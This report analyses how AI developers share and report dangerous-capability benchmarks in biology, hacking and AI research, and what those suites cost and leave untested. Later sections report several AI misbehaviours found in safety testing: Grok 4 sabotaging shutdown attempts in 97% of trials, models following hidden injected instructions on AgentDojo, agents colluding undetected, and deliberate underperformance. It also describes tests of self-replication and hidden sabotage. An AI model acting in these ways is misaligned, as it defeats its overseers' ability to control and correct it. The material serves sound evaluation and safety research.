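The apparent fall in biology is entirely due to Meta. It had disclosed no details in 2025, and the 2026 index describes its biology tests without naming the suites. If Meta also ran the VCT, the overlap would still be 100%. With so few developers, a single decision can change these figures a lot. For example, if Google began reporting Cybench, the overlap in hacking would double to 40%.

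On this measure, different organisations' tests overlap a lot in biology, little in hacking and AI research, and hardly at all in scheming. A likely reason is that writing a good test is harder than borrowing one. Few AI companies employ enough virologists to write hundreds of questions and have other virologists check them, so a ready-made test that comes with expert scores is very useful to them.

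AI developers already have the best material for testing whether models can do AI research. One of OpenAI's tests consists of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, and another consists of 20 problems that each delayed its staff by at least a day. OpenAI could not release either test without revealing details of its research, and a public substitute would probably be a worse measure of whether a model can do the work of OpenAI's engineers.

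Tests of scheming often depend on access that outsiders don't have. To test Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and counted how often the model misbehaved. Anthropic monitored how Mythos 5.1 behaved in its staff's daily use. Nobody could release that data as a downloadable benchmark, but other organisations might be able to use the same methods.

### How little a shared suite can mean

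Two developers count as overlapping if they share one suite, however many other tests each runs. This can exaggerate the overlap, as the biology sections of the September cards show. Anthropic describes five kinds of automated test and OpenAI describes ten, including two that it is retiring. Of the 13 different tests, they share two (about 15%), the VCT and the Dyno test, and only one of these is a public suite.

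The rest of the 13 cover a wide range of topics. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. OpenAI uses unpublished laboratory data to test whether a model can predict which bat coronaviruses will enter the cells of which mammals. Anthropic also had experts and non-experts try to plan an attack with the model's help. Without the VCT, both companies would lose a useful comparison but keep most of their coverage of biology.

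Developers that report the same test can also be using different versions of it. In November 2025 Google used a version of the VCT in which the model picks a single answer, and xAI used only the questions without images. OpenAI uses the multiple-response version with images. Of the six pairs of developers that shared the test, at most one, Anthropic and OpenAI, ran it in the same form. The overlap in biology was therefore closer to 17% than to 100% for the purpose of comparing scores. The differences matter less for coverage, since all the versions cover virology experiments.

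Anthropic and OpenAI judge the scores by different standards. Anthropic calls a score notable if it matches the average expert's 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. A model that scored 25% would meet Anthropic's standard but not OpenAI's. Their best models now exceed both thresholds, with Mythos 5.1 scoring 58% and Astra about 56%.

The gap between those two scores also does not show which model knows more virology. Astra refuses some of the questions, and its score rises to 63% if OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. Anthropic measured some of its biology scores on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, partly to avoid this problem. Small software changes can also affect scores. When Anthropic updated its implementation of the VCT, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56%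 to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard either change as meaningful.

Meta's and Anthropic's Cybench scores are not directly comparable. Meta gave its model up to 30 attempts at each challenge and accepted as many as 100 guesses at the flag, while Anthropic counts single attempts.

Counting suites, though, understates how alike the tests are in one respect. All four developers that reported hacking tests in November 2025 used capture-the-flag exercises, whether public or private. Google took its hardest set from Hack The Box, which also supplied many of Cybench's tasks. Developers can therefore miss the same danger without running the same suite, because private exercises leave much the same things untested as public ones. Most of the developers also run simulated networks and multi-stage attacks, which reduces that risk. OpenAI had 15 such scenarios by the time it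 tested GPT-5.5, up from five for GPT-5, and Google had added a set of complete attacks.

### Reported tests and actual tests

All these figures describe the tests that developers disclosed, which can differ greatly from the tests they ran. Z.ai, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had run its final safety evaluations on the same version of GLM-5 that it released, but gave no details of them. The table therefore lists no tests for Z.ai, although the company evidently ran some.

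A change in disclosure can look like a change in testing. In 2025, Meta said experts had designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 could help people attack others with chemical or biological weapons, but it didn't say what those evaluations were. Its 2026 report on Muse Spark has almost 20 pages on such tests. Meta may well have expanded its testing in between, but readers can't tell by how much from the two documents.

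The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It sent all nine developers a survey to fill some of the gaps, but only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

Counting undisclosed tests could only increase the number of pairs of developers in a given group that share a suite. If Google had privately run Cybench, for instance, it would share a suite with Meta and xAI. The proportion of tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have in common, now 15%, could rise or fall. It would probably fall, because a developer has less reason to hide a result on a public suite than on a private test, whose description might give ideas to an attacker or a rival.

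Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, looked for reported results from seven leading models on nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, a category that includes Cybench and WMDP alongside tests of bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. It found none for most combinations of model and benchmark. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 has one on StrongREJECT, a test of whether people can trick a model into harmful answers. By contrast, almost all of these developers report results on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and SWE-bench Verified.

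Stanford HAI concludes that developers do test for these risks internally but rarely disclose the results on a common set of benchmarks. That is fair for bias and misuse tests, but it understates how much developers report about dangerous capabilities. The nine benchmarks in its report include neither the VCT nor LAB-Bench, the two biology suites that developers most often had in common in 2025. The report also records nothing for xAI's Grok 4.1, although the Future of Life Institute found WMDP and Cybench in that model's card. Two careful surveys can therefore reach different results on whether a developer uses a suite, depending on which documents the surveyors checked.

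### Benchmarks in launch announcements

Launch announcements show more broadly how far developers agree on benchmarks. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks from 139 releases.

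Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. About 7% appeared in releases from six or more developers. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%.

This is consistent with Stanford HAI's finding that nearly all developers report the same few capability benchmarks, because developers can share those few while also using many others that hardly anyone shares. It also suggests that the weak overlap in tests of hacking and AI research is not specific to safety. Developers have a commercial reason to make their models easy to compare on mathematics and coding, yet most of the benchmarks they highlight are used by only one developer. Some of this is deliberate,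 since developers wholly or partly wrote 36 of the benchmarks on which they presented their own models.

None of the 231 benchmarks addresses safety. Baack and colleagues collected press releases and company blog posts but not model cards, where developers usually report their safety tests, so the absence shows only what developers advertised in 2025, not what they tested. Advertising still affects how suites spread. If a developer's rivals all advertise their AIME scores, it has to report its own or explain to customers why it hasn't, but few customers will notice a missing WMDP score. The pressure to match others is probably weaker for safety suites, and comes mainly from researchers, officials and journalists who read model cards.

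Hacking may be becoming an exception. OpenAI's launch page for Astra presents the model's perfect score on ExploitBench next to results in mathematics and reasoning, as further evidence of its ability. Z.ai similarly reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a suite that Anthropic was then using to assess risk. The Future of Life Institute does not count Z.ai's result as a safety test because the company offered it as evidence of skill, although the score would be equally informative to someone worried about cyberattacks. If buyers start to compare models on hacking, developers may converge on a suite for reasons that have little to do with how well it measures danger.

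### Outside tests of models whose developers report little

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral disclosed no dangerous-capability tests for the models in the 2026 index. For the two Chinese companies, this may partly reflect the rules they work under. The Future of Life Institute notes that China had no binding national rules for assessing the most serious risks from advanced AI, and that Chinese companies tend to follow regulators' expectations more than the voluntary commitments common in the United States. Anyone who wants to know what these models can do has to test them without the developers' help, which public suites make much easier.

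Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, does this continuously. In November 2025 it launched a monitoring platform that runs open benchmarks on models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. The platform covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and tests both what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. A reader can therefore compare a DeepSeek model with an OpenAI one, even though only OpenAI publishes its own results. Because the same tester produces both scores, they avoid some of the differences in versions and software that make system cards hard to compare.

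The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, took a similar approach in a July 2025 risk report. It tested Chinese and Western models for seven risks, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, self-replication and scheming, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but in biology and chemistry the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards. The report covered a much wider range of subjects than the companies' own disclosures, partly because the laboratory added its own experiments where it had no suitable public suite.

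Outside testers have less access to a model than its developer does, which can distort their results. On a private set of 60 questions about laboratory know-how for biological weapons, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 90% when it counted them as right. OpenAI could calculate both scores because it had tools for detecting refusals and knew to look for them. An outsider who ran a similar test through the public service and recorded only correct answers could mistake refusals for an inability to answer. The problem is smaller for models with downloadable weights, including many of the leading Chinese models, because testers can retrain them to stop refusing.

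An outside group with a modest budget is more likely to run each suite in its standard form than to spend weeks on elicitation, so its scores are better for ranking models than for showing the most that any of them could do. Testing depends most on public suites for models from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic's and OpenAI's private tests may catch a danger in their own models that the public suites miss, but nobody outside DeepSeek or Alibaba is likely to run an equivalent test on their models unless a government institute or a well-funded laboratory takes an interest.

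## What organisations save by sharing tests

Outsiders can test a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba on a small budget mainly because somebody else has already paid to build the tests. Organisations rarely publish what a test cost to build, but the few available figures suggest that most of the expense comes before anyone runs it on a model.

### The cost of building a test

The clearest cost figure is for WMDP, at more than $48 per question based on the total that Li and colleagues report. Four-option questions like these are among the cheapest kinds of test to write. SecureBio discarded more than a third of the questions that virologists wrote for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

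Human baselines also take a lot of expert time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* draws on about 460 attempts by professionals. METR paid them bonuses for success and speed, and recorded them to prevent cheating. The study could use only 286 of the attempts, because the others failed, broke the rules or concerned tasks outside the study. For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 expert attempts, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). At up to eight hours each, that is as much as 568 hours, or about 14 working weeks for one person.

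Anyone who runs the test afterwards can reuse the expert baseline for free. Reflection, the company that developed Beam, compared its model with human experts on four of SecureBio's biology tests without recruiting any experts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam scores 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Most readers would learn little from that score if SecureBio had not already found that 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

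The work of building sandboxes and other software is harder to estimate. The best indication is Apollo Research's remark that some features of Inspect would have taken it months to build. Sharing software also lets one user find a fault that affects many. When Reflection ran three of the biology tests in Inspect, the instructions used `$LETTERS` as a placeholder for the options a model chose. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software then treated those answers as missing. If a model got half the questions right but copied the sign one time in ten, it would score 45% instead of 50%. Reflection removed the sign before marking, but until somebody corrects the shared version, other users' scores will be slightly too low for some models.

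### A worked comparison

Suppose that *N* organisations want to test for the same danger. Building a test costs *B*, adapting an existing one to an organisation's own systems costs *a*, and running it on a model costs *r*. The total costs are

$$\text{separate tests} = N(B + r) \qquad \text{shared test} = B + N(a + r)$$

This example uses ten organisations and illustrative figures of *B* = $500,000, *a* = $30,000 and *r* = $20,000. The building cost is higher than WMDP's because it covers a human baseline and a sandbox as well as the tasks. Ten separate tests would cost 10 × $520,000, or $5.2 million, while a shared test would cost $500,000 + 10 × $50,000, or $1 million.

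Subtracting one formula from the other gives a saving of (*N* − 1)*B* − *Na*. The running cost cancels out because every organisation still runs the test itself. The table shows how the saving changes with the assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Separate tests | Shared test | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten organisations, one model each | $5.2 million | $1.0 million | $4.2 million (81%) |
| Two organisations, one model each | $1.04 million | $0.6 million | $0.44 million (42%) |
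| Ten organisations, 20 models each | $9.0 million | $4.8 million | $4.2 million (47%) |
| Ten organisations, of which only three would have built a test | $1.56 million | $1.0 million | $0.56 million (36%) |

The last case is probably the most realistic. If no shared test existed, a small institute without virologists or security engineers would test nothing or ask a few informal questions rather than spend $500,000 on its own test. Sharing therefore saves much less than $4.2 million, but it lets seven more organisations test for the danger, which is its main benefit to them.

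The formula also leaves out who pays. The organisation that builds the test spends $500,000 that the other nine don't, so each would rather wait for another to build it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everybody needs and nobody has enough reason to build alone. This may be why none of the five main suites came from a company that builds leading models.

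### Running costs and shared results

Running costs matter more as organisations reuse a test on successive models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes safety testing largely similar to Grok 4's, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* still lists the VCT. In the 20-model case, the ten organisations spend $4 million of their $4.8 million on running the test.

Question sets are cheap to run, and testers can often shorten them. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites work that estimated scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 of them, with an error of about 2%. Tests of agents are much harder to shorten, because each task takes many steps and the outcome varies from run to run. The best available method cuts their cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 without changing the ranking of the models.

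The same article estimates that testing one model once costs $140 to $840 in graphics-chip time on RE-Bench, about $5,500 on MLE-bench and about $9,500 on PaperBench. Running PaperBench eight times, to see how reliable a model is, would cost about $76,000. Academic groups and government safety institutes are now often limited by money before expertise, and downloading a test for free does little to help those that can't afford to run it.

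Sharing results would reduce this cost too. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model. In the example with 20 models, one organisation could build the test and do all the runs for $930,000, but the other nine would then have no independent check on its results.

Every Eval Ever is a common file format and public collection intended to make evaluation results reusable. Its software converts the output of Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness into the format. By May 2026 the collection contained results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating roughly 230,000 of these evaluations would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mostly on the price of the model. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and leave out the extra cost of agents and repeated runs, so the true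 cost is probably much higher. But a result is only worth reusing if other organisations can tell how it was produced.

### Whether published scores are comparable

Comparability is the easiest benefit of sharing tests to lose. Batzner and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on the MMLU benchmark when run with HELM and 48.8% when run with lm-evaluation-harness. The 15-point gap came from the evaluation software.

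Using the same software does not always make results comparable. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with HELM's official records, question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different examples because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only blank answers, all marked wrong, while the new run produced real answers. Readers could not have discovered either problem from the overall scores alone.

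*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such gaps are. An Evaluation Card combines information about a model, a benchmark and the runs that link them, and flags what is missing. In June 2026 the cards covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and almost 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Most of the data came from Every Eval Ever, so the two projects are not independent sources of evidence.

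Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. This figure may overstate how rarely organisations run the same benchmark on the same model, because the method groups reporters by their relationship to the developer, so two outside groups can count as one party. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 41% of the models had results from at least two sources, but only 3% had results from both the developer and an outsider. The 98.2% figure is better evidence that readers can seldom check a developer's score against an outsider's.

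In 181 cases, several organisations had reported a score for the same model on the same measure. In 94 of these (52%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a test marked out of 100. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models under one name.

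Reuel and colleagues apply the same 5% limit to every benchmark and make no allowance for chance. On a suite with 40 tasks, such as Cybench, a difference of three tasks would exceed that limit. The 181 groups are also a tiny part of the collection, and most of the benchmarks measure ordinary abilities rather than dangerous ones. The audit therefore gives no reliable rate of disagreement for safety tests, but it shows that two organisations can easily get different scores on benchmarks with the same name.

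Readers usually can't find out why. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results were missing at least one required setting. The basic settings were temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and maximum answer length. Results for agents also required details such as the limits on a run. In 180 cases where the developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may be in papers that the collection didn't capture, but a reader would have to look for them.

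### Different tests under one name

System cards describe their tests more fully than leaderboards do, but they also leave gaps. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, such as the number of questions, the scoring rule, the elicitation and the human baseline. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, resolved disagreements with a third, and invited the companies to object.

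Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one card. No card met the other seven, which include a full account of elicitation and an example question. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in OpenAI's card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and five of 19 in Google's. Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were unusually detailed, so other developers' cards from that spring were probably worse. They also think reporting has improved over time.

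All three cards included a version of the VCT, but the choice of version can affect how models compare. In OpenAI's version, the models picked one answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later gave the two models its harder multiple-response version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format didn't show this nine-point improvement, perhaps because both models were close to the highest score it allowed.

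The format also affects the comparison with people. On the same version, o3 did twice as well as the experts. Comparing its 59% with the experts' 22.1%, which was on the harder version, would make it seem to have done almost three times as well. Reed and colleagues found that Google's card gave margins of error for its VCT score but no expert baseline, while the other two cards gave a baseline but no margins of error.

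Leaving out questions, as xAI and Reflection did with the VCT's image questions, makes it hard to compare scores between models. Beam scored 52% on the text-only part, while OpenAI's Astra scored about 56% on a version with images. Nobody can tell from these two scores which model knows more virology, because the image questions might be easier or harder for a model than the others. Beam can still be compared with experts, because the text-only questions have their own expert baseline. Reflection's report warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test.

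Google DeepMind's omission of two RE-Bench environments raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a model has a normalised score of 1.2 on each of the five environments Google ran and would score 0.4 on each of the other two. It would average 1.2 on Google's version, appearing to beat METR's own solutions, but 0.97 on the full suite, just short of them. Readers can recalculate another developer's average over the same five environments only if that developer publishes its score for each one.

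Developers can prevent much of this confusion by naming the version they ran. OpenAI's card for o3 did this for its open-ended ProtocolQA, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists an open-ended ProtocolQA separately from LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions.

### What survives when organisations share only the name

Two organisations may both report results on "VCT" or "RE-Bench" but use different questions, answer formats or software. They still avoid most of the cost of building a test, but the other benefits of sharing depend on how closely their versions match.

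| Benefit of sharing | What remains if only the name is the same |
|---|---|
| Less expert time spent writing and checking tasks | Nearly all of it, if both versions draw on the same pool of tasks |
| A ready-made human baseline | Only as much as experts completed on the same tasks in the same format |
| Less work on sandboxes and other software | Little, if each organisation builds its own set-up |
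| Faster discovery of errors | Corrections to the tasks help everyone, while corrections to the software help only its users |
| Entry for small institutes | Most of it, provided that they can afford the runs |
| Comparison with other organisations' scores | Very little when scores are close, though a large gap may still mean something |

If each organisation in the illustrative calculation had to spend $100,000 on its own software instead of $30,000 on adapting the shared version, the saving would fall from $4.2 million to $3.5 million. Most of the saving would remain because it comes from building the test only once.

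An organisation that needs a reliable comparison can run all the models itself. Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open models on its biology benchmarks, three times each, with the same marking rules. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does this on a smaller scale with WMDP. The coding model CWM scored 78.1% on the biology questions, while three other open models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. A public suite makes such comparisons possible even when nobody's published scores match, but the tester has to pay for every run, and Reflection needed 39 for each benchmark. The set-up can still favour some models, as the stray dollar sign would have done if Reflection had not noticed it.

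## Capabilities that the shared suites leave out

The five main suites cover hacking, biology, chemistry and research engineering. None of them tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers, escape human oversight, manipulate people, or help someone build a radiological or nuclear weapon. Published tests exist for several of these abilities, but developers have not agreed on any of them as a standard.

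### An audit of general benchmarks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks under headings from the European Union's code of practice. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as hacking and long-term planning, and nine "propensities", or tendencies, such as inventing facts. A question could count under several headings.

There were too many questions to label by hand, so the team used a model as the judge. To choose one, they compared the labels of three models with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Gemini then labelled the full set and found no questions on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

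The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. Prandi and colleagues started from the benchmarks that five large companies commonly reported and kept those that might be relevant to the code's headings. This left MMLU (academic knowledge), BBQ (social bias), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). They left out SecureBio's tests, though they noted that OpenAI and Anthropic used them, and the set also lacks WMDP, Cybench and RE-Bench. The audit therefore shows that general benchmarks reveal little about dangerous capabilities, but it does not show this for public benchmarks as a whole.

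The table compares the audit's counts for the most relevant headings with what the five shared suites would add. It uses the conference version of WMDP.

| Heading in the EU code | Questions in the six benchmarks | What the five shared suites add |
|---|---:|---|
| Hacking | 31 | 1,987 WMDP questions and 40 Cybench tasks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 1,681 WMDP questions and 322 in the Virology Capabilities Test, none of them radiological or nuclear |
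| Automated AI research | 0 | Seven RE-Bench environments |
| Planning over long periods | 851 | RE-Bench, for projects of about a day |
| Autonomy | 5 | Some evidence from Cybench and RE-Bench |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | 642 | Nothing |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | Nothing |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | Nothing |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | Nothing on replication, indirect evidence on improvement from RE-Bench |
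| Colluding or clashing with other AI systems | 0 | Nothing |

The shared suites fill most of the gaps in testing for hacking, biology and chemistry, and begin to fill those for AI research. The number of items is a poor guide to coverage, since seven day-long engineering problems probably reveal more about a model's ability to do AI research than 700 exam questions would. The suites do little to test capabilities that involve a model acting against its overseers or alongside other models.

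The human check of Gemini's labels is weak evidence about the rarest headings. By Gemini's own counts, a sample of 597 questions drawn in this way would contain about 0.1 questions on hacking, so it probably contained none. The high kappas therefore mostly reflect how well Gemini recognised common headings such as invented facts. Still, random mistakes probably don't explain the zeros. Even if Gemini missed half of all relevant questions, the chance of it missing ten out of ten would be only about 1 in 1,000. It could have misapplied a heading altogether, but exam questions are unlikely to test self-replication in any case.

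The audit's percentages are less reliable than its zeros. MMLU supplies 115,700 of the questions, but its scored test has only about 14,000, so most of them are presumably practice questions included in the download. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the headings into four broad risks and assigned 88.2% of the questions to harmful manipulation, because they counted invented facts and social bias as components of manipulation and treated wrong answers to factual exam questions as invented facts. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern manipulating, persuading or deceiving anyone. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions under "loss of control" concern misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories.

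Public tests exist for all four of the code's broad risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and ran them on 18 models. But their index measures whether a model behaves safely, for example by refusing a harmful request, and not what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Capability enters only as a general intelligence score, whose weight dashboard users can adjust. Emmerson and colleagues also acknowledge that coverage is uneven, with some harms covered weakly or not at all.

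They found another kind of gap within the risks they did cover. They reworded each item, changed its tone or placed it in a realistic work setting. Scoring models on their worst response to each item, rather than averaging the responses, lowered safety scores by 14 to 37 points. Some drop would occur even if the wording made no difference, because a model's answers vary and only the worst one counts. A human rater also judged that only 83% of the sampled changes preserved the original harm. Even so, drops of this size suggest that a suite with one fixed wording per item can miss dangerous behaviour in the subjects it tests.

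### Surveys of safety benchmarks

General benchmarks were an easy target for an audit, since nobody designed them to measure danger. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks made for safety. They classified each by whether people were aware of the risk it addressed and how well they understood it:

- 170 benchmarks (81%) test known risks in predefined ways, for instance with a fixed list of prompts meant to trick a model into a harmful answer.
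- 33 search for new forms of a risk that people already expect, often by altering prompts automatically.
- Five test problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers tend to overlook, such as errors on data unlike the training data.
- Two look for dangers that nobody has anticipated, for instance by having a language model write the tests.

The 81% figure is partly excusable. Hacking and biological weapons are known risks, and testers who worry about them should test for them. A fixed set of tasks can also hardly target a danger that its writers have not thought of. A more avoidable fault is that only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state what they leave out. Users of the other 138 have to work that out themselves, and those in a hurry may take a good score as evidence about the whole subject. WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test do better in this respect, since both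 describe the hazardous material that was removed.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions. A benchmark can therefore test for a danger without showing whether the model's failures were trivial or catastrophic. The review counts each benchmark once, however many people run it, so its figures describe the benchmarks researchers have written rather than the ones companies use.

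Surveys of AI agents show in more detail what the five shared suites leave out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 benchmarks with a list of ten risks. Four or five benchmarks focus on each of the more familiar risks, such as deliberate misuse and hostile instructions hidden in web pages. The table shows five other risks for which the survey found notable gaps.

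| Risk | Benchmarks mainly about it | What they leave out |
|---|---:|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | Errors that spread from agent to agent in real use |
| Memory | 7 | Safety instructions that an agent loses when it condenses a long history |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | Deception under realistic working conditions |
| The agent's surroundings | 3 | Nearly everything except household robots |
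| Robustness | 0 | Whether an agent stays safe when the wording changes or an early step goes wrong |

The six benchmarks on autonomy cover some of the headings under which Prandi and colleagues found nothing. RepliBench has 86 tasks on self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can complete a hidden harmful task while appearing to do its assigned work. Another benchmark tests whether models sabotage attempts to shut them down, which Grok 4 did in 97% of trials. All six date from 2025 or 2026, so they have had less time to spread than WMDP or Cybench. The survey also accepted benchmarks with a detailed published method but unpublished tasks, so outsiders may not be able to download all of them.

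Short tasks that test the parts of a dangerous ability separately might also show that a model has every part without showing whether it can combine them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the UK AI Security Institute's results for two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks related to self-replication. Both did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at other steps. But a model that escaped human control would have to combine several such abilities in the right order and over a long time.

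The 40 tests also have similar conditions. In 34, the agent works in a sandbox, and 26 give it only a fixed, limited set of tools. An agent may appear safe in these conditions because it has no opportunity to do much harm. One researcher first assigned the benchmarks to risks, and three AI models then flagged doubtful assignments for review. The models suggested changes to fewer than 1% of the entries, but Li, Fung and colleagues acknowledge that this low rate probably overstates how reliable the assignments are.

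They also ran four of the benchmarks on 12 models to see whether they ranked the models similarly. Kendall's W, which is 1 if several rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.10. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on a test of whether agents break rules to reach a target, but it followed hostile hidden instructions in every case on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 did worst on the rule-breaking test and best on AgentDojo. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, so there was no strong reason to expect their rankings to agree. Still, the result means that a good score on one risk is little evidence about a risk that nobody tested.

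Two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both cover the risk of hidden instructions, but GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the worst possible score on AgentDojo and the best possible score on InjecAgent. A tester who ran only InjecAgent could mark the risk as tested and still miss most of the problem.

### Why some dangers are hard to put in a public suite

A computer has to be able to mark a benchmark cheaply, which favours short tasks with one right answer. Cybench's harness only has to compare the submitted flag with the correct one. Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 28 use fixed marking rules. It is much harder to write such a rule for whether an agent tried to hide its intentions, because the evidence may be a small omission deep in a long log. A model can read the logs instead, but the survey cites research in which using a model as a judge was not enough to detect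 agents that were secretly colluding.

Test writers also need to agree on what they are looking for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds some converging evidence for certain relevant properties of models and mixed evidence for others, partly because many evaluations never clearly define the property they claim to measure. People can agree on whether a password was stolen, but they may disagree about whether an agent that requests extra computing power is seeking power or doing its job. A model may also perform badly on purpose, which makes a negative result hard to interpret.

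Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, considers hacking tests fairly mature but tests of manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage, as these difficulties would suggest. One of his examples of a manipulation test is OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one model tries to talk another into giving it money. A computer can easily check whether the money changed hands, but a model that can fool another model may not be able to fool a person.

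Secrecy explains other gaps. The worry that led WMDP's writers to remove their most sensitive questions also applies to radiological and nuclear weapons. Governments also classify much of the information needed to test nuclear-weapons knowledge realistically. Public suites therefore tend to be weakest on the details that would most help an attacker.

A study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights shows why the radiological gap matters. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. One group used a search engine, and another had a model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second.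 Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only in the radiological domain. Someone who relied on WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench would have tested the model on chemistry and biology but not on the radiological domain. The study tested written plans, not anyone's ability to carry them out. It also took place before release, so the finding does not describe the model customers eventually used. Amazon used the results when deciding on safeguards.

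Studies with people also cost far more than benchmark runs. Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 novices for their comparison on computer-based biology tasks, and ten of them worked on the tasks over two months. Reflection ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. Participants had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. A company can run a trial like this for each new model but may learn little from it.

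*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to reuse expensive trials. Researchers would first measure uplift as

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

and then estimate how uplift depends on benchmark scores:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

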